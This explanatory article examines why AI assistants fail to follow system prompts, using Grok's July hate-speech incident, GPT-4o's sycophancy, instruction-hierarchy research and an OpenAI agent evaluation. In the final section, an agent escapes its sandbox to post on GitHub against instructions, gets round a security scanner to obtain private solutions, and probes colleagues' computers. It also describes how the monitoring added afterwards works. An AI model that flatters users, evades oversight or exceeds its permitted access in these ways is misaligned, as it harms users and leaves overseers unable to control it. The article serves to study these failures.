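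xAI's staff ran ablations to find out which instructions caused the harm, removing or changing parts of the prompt and comparing the replies. They identified three. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third was to reply like a human and keep the post engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its core values and to reinforce leanings users had already shown in a thread, including hate speech.

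The instruction to match the tone of a thread can reinforce its own effect. If a user posts something hateful and Grok answers in a similar tone, that answer becomes part of the thread Grok reads before its next reply. The instruction then applies to Grok's own words as well.

xAI published no figures from the ablations, and nobody else could repeat them without the model and the code. But outsiders could compare the blamed instructions with the published prompts. The independent researcher Simon Willison did so and found that the line about offending people appeared nowhere in their history. Before xAI's explanation, he had guessed that the lines added on 6 July were the root of the problem, which was a reasonable guess from the public files and, if xAI is right, a wrong one.

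Some independent evidence supports the claim that the instructions were old. xAI's full list also includes an instruction not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Fortune (2025) described a similar warning in a prompt update from about two months earlier. Willison found no similar earlier record of the line about offending people.

Publishing the prompt gave the public less oversight than xAI had suggested in May. Staff updated the files in the repository by hand, and the model received text from code that combined a prompt with other instructions, the thread and search results. Willison recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever it deployed a new prompt. That would keep the published files current, but readers would still need to know what the code adds to them.

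### Whether a prompt was enough

Many observers doubted that a prompt change could turn a well-trained assistant into an admirer of Hitler. Willison quotes the programmer Ian Bicking, who called that explanation credulous because a small edit can't push other models into such behaviour. Bicking added that even if the edit did unlock it, xAI's approach to safety must have been much looser than other companies'. In *No, Grok, No*, written before xAI gave its explanation, the blogger thezvi was also very confident that adding the published line about politically incorrect claims would have done nothing comparable to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. His judgment did not cover the three instructions that xAI later named.

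His post contains evidence for and against xAI's explanation. By all reports he had seen, Grok behaved normally in its private chat tab while the public bot went wrong. If both used the same weights, the cause must lie in the public bot's instructions, code or surrounding posts, as xAI claims. But he also describes an earlier round of replies about Jewish executives and Hollywood "subversion", which seem to have followed the weekend upgrade. If those replies came before the code update late on 7 July, the update can't explain them. He thought xAI had probably also fine-tuned the model, and he quotes an observer who noticed that a larger prompt change had removed warnings to treat posts and search results with caution.

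These explanations are compatible. An instruction to match a hostile thread can only bring out text that the weights already make likely, and good safety training makes praise of Hitler very unlikely under almost any prompt. Musk himself soon pointed to the weights. According to News From The States, he wrote that his team had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt and failed because "too much garbage" was coming from the foundation model. In August, xAI sent members of the House of Representatives a letter, which Jewish Insider obtained, calling the episode "a bug, plain and simple". Senator Rosen's office has published her complaint that the company answered none of the questions in a separate bipartisan letter.

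xAI fixed the immediate problem easily, by deleting the old instructions, rebuilding the surrounding code and publishing a new prompt. But within days it was editing prompts again, this time for the newly released Grok 4. When someone asked the model for its surname, it searched the web, found the "MechaHitler" jokes and repeated the name. It also sometimes looked up Musk's opinion on a topic before giving its own.

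xAI added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. Another was to avoid searching in response to questions about Grok's own identity, and xAI later extended it with the words "even when asked". Someone had apparently found a request that the first version didn't cover. An author of such rules has to anticipate what users will ask and also what a search will return.

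### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, an OpenAI update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes answers that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company completed the release on Friday, 25 April, edited the system prompt late on Sunday, and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

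OpenAI didn't publish the edit, but someone had extracted the prompt before and after it. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) shows that the old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user's tone and preferences during the conversation. In the new one, OpenAI asked for directness and warned against flattery. When Grok failed in July, its prompt also contained an instruction to match the user's tone. Similar wording thus accompanied flattery in ChatGPT and hate speech in Grok, two assistants with different weights and very different conversations as input.

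Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, wrote that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects" and that the team had found an antidote. OpenAI later attributed the behavior mainly to training. It trains its models by reinforcement learning on a weighted combination of reward signals, and the update had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy.

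Suppose an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the reward, the honest answer earns more reward, 0.80 to 0.66. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer earns more, 0.75 to 0.65. In that case, training makes flattery more likely even though nobody asked for it.

A new instruction can counteract such a tendency but does not remove it from the weights. OpenAI said the edit was meant to reduce much of the harm quickly, but did not report how much sycophancy remained before the rollback. The edit specifically targeted flattery, while the update had also changed how the model responded to anger, doubt and impulsive plans. If the old prompt had been the whole cause, replacing it would probably have been enough, but the rollback suggests that OpenAI did not think the new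 prompt was sufficient. Rolling back took longer and lost whatever the update had improved, but it also removed the effects of the new reward signals.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company released a sycophantic version of GPT‑4o. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model whose goals clearly differed from the ones it wanted. No test before release measured sycophancy, users in a trial liked the new version, and management overruled expert testers who thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI has since promised to add a sycophancy test and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account of the episode, described planned changes to both training methods and system prompts.

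### How a model learns whose instructions count

Grok, in its July failure, and GPT-4o, in its sycophancy, both went along with users too readily. An operator's instruction controls an assistant only if the model gives it priority over what users write. The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any retrieved web pages as a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens marking where each part begins. The attention mechanism doesn't favour any part over another, so training has to teach the model what the markers mean.

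In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed which instructions a model should follow when they conflict. The developer's system prompt comes first, then the user's messages, then text from tools such as web searches. They used synthetic examples to train GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow this order. For compatible instructions, they split a request, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts, placed the parts at different levels, and trained the model to follow them all. When a lower-ranking instruction conflicted with a higher one, they trained the model to answer as if it had not seen the lower one.

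Wallace and colleagues reported a 63% improvement in resistance to system prompt extraction. The model also became more resistant to types of attack that weren't in its training data, but it refused some harmless requests that resembled attacks. Retrieved text is a particular concern for an assistant like Grok, because anyone can write a post containing instructions that a search may later bring into the model's input.

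The order of authority is a learned tendency, so it can fail even without an attacker. In *Control Illusion* (2025), Yilin Geng and colleagues tested six models with simple formatting conflicts, such as a system prompt that requires capital letters and a user message that requires lower case. They also swapped the two requirements, so a model that ignores the markers and always writes in lower case would still obey the system prompt in half of the tests.

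On average, each of the six models obeyed the system prompt less than half of the time. They strongly preferred certain requirements, wherever these appeared. Attributing an instruction to an authority, an expert or a majority influenced them more than placing it in the system prompt did. Geng and colleagues suggest that the models had learned these social cues from ordinary text before being trained to recognise the markers.

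In *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025), Norman Mu and colleagues built tests from real prompts that developers had published for custom chatbots. Models often failed to apply relevant rules or complied with users who asked for something the prompt forbade, and they followed the rules less reliably as the number of rules grew. Some decline is expected even if each rule works well by itself. If a model follows each of 20 rules 98% of the time and its lapses are independent, it follows all of them in only 67% of answers.

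Fine-tuning on realistic examples improved obedience considerably. So did a method called classifier-free guidance, which requires no training. The software runs the model with and without the guiding text and exaggerates the difference between the scores s that each possible next token receives:

adjusted score = s without + γ · (s with − s without)

With γ = 1, this is the ordinary prompted model. If the prompt raises a token's score from 1 to 2, γ = 1.5 raises it to 2.5. The method resembles activation steering derived from a prompt, except that it changes the model's output scores. It needs roughly twice the computation, and it can only strengthen an effect that the prompt already has.

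Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, did better on some of Mu and colleagues' tests but not all. Both papers tested models that companies have since replaced, so their results are a better guide to the kinds of failure to look for than to how often current assistants don't follow their system prompts.

### An agent that posted to GitHub

More recent evidence comes from agents, systems in which a language model carries out a long series of actions by itself. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company built to work alone for very long periods and was testing internally. In one evaluation, the model had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, a task from a public competition called the NanoGPT speedrun. It found a useful new method. Its instructions were to post results only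 to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the competition's instructions were to submit them on GitHub.

The model followed the competition's instructions. The sandbox it ran in was supposed to block outside access, so it spent about an hour finding a weakness and then posted the result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

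Text from a repository ranks below a direct instruction in the order that Wallace and colleagues proposed. Here the model followed the repository text instead, although nobody had written it as an attack. OpenAI reports that earlier models failed to find a weakness in the sandbox and gave up on the GitHub submission, so their apparent obedience on this task came at least partly from a lack of persistence or skill.

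OpenAI also found that its models remembered instructions less well as a task went on. The competition for attention that weakens prefixes and short prompts could contribute to this. But forgetting doesn't explain another case, in which the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked it, it found a way around the scanner and stated this purpose in both its comments to the user and its reasoning.

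Long tasks also give rare lapses more chances to occur. If steps are independent, an agent that complies at each step with a probability of 99.9% has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation. A series of acceptable steps can also lead to a result that the user would have forbidden.

OpenAI paused internal access to the model and added safeguards, most of them outside the prompt. A monitoring system now reviews the model's whole sequence of actions for signs that it is bypassing a restriction, and can pause the session and alert the user. Users can inspect long sessions more easily. The company also turned the observed failures into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks and to take fewer unwanted actions without permission.

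To test the monitoring, OpenAI reran a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. In one case, the model explored other computers on the internal network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to get into some belonging to other employees. In another, it ran a command to stop every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out.

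OpenAI didn't publish the number of reruns or the share of actions caught, and a rerun doesn't always reproduce the original behaviour. The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and the company was still trying to reduce needless interruptions. OpenAI restored limited internal access and reported on 20 July 2026 that it had seen no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.
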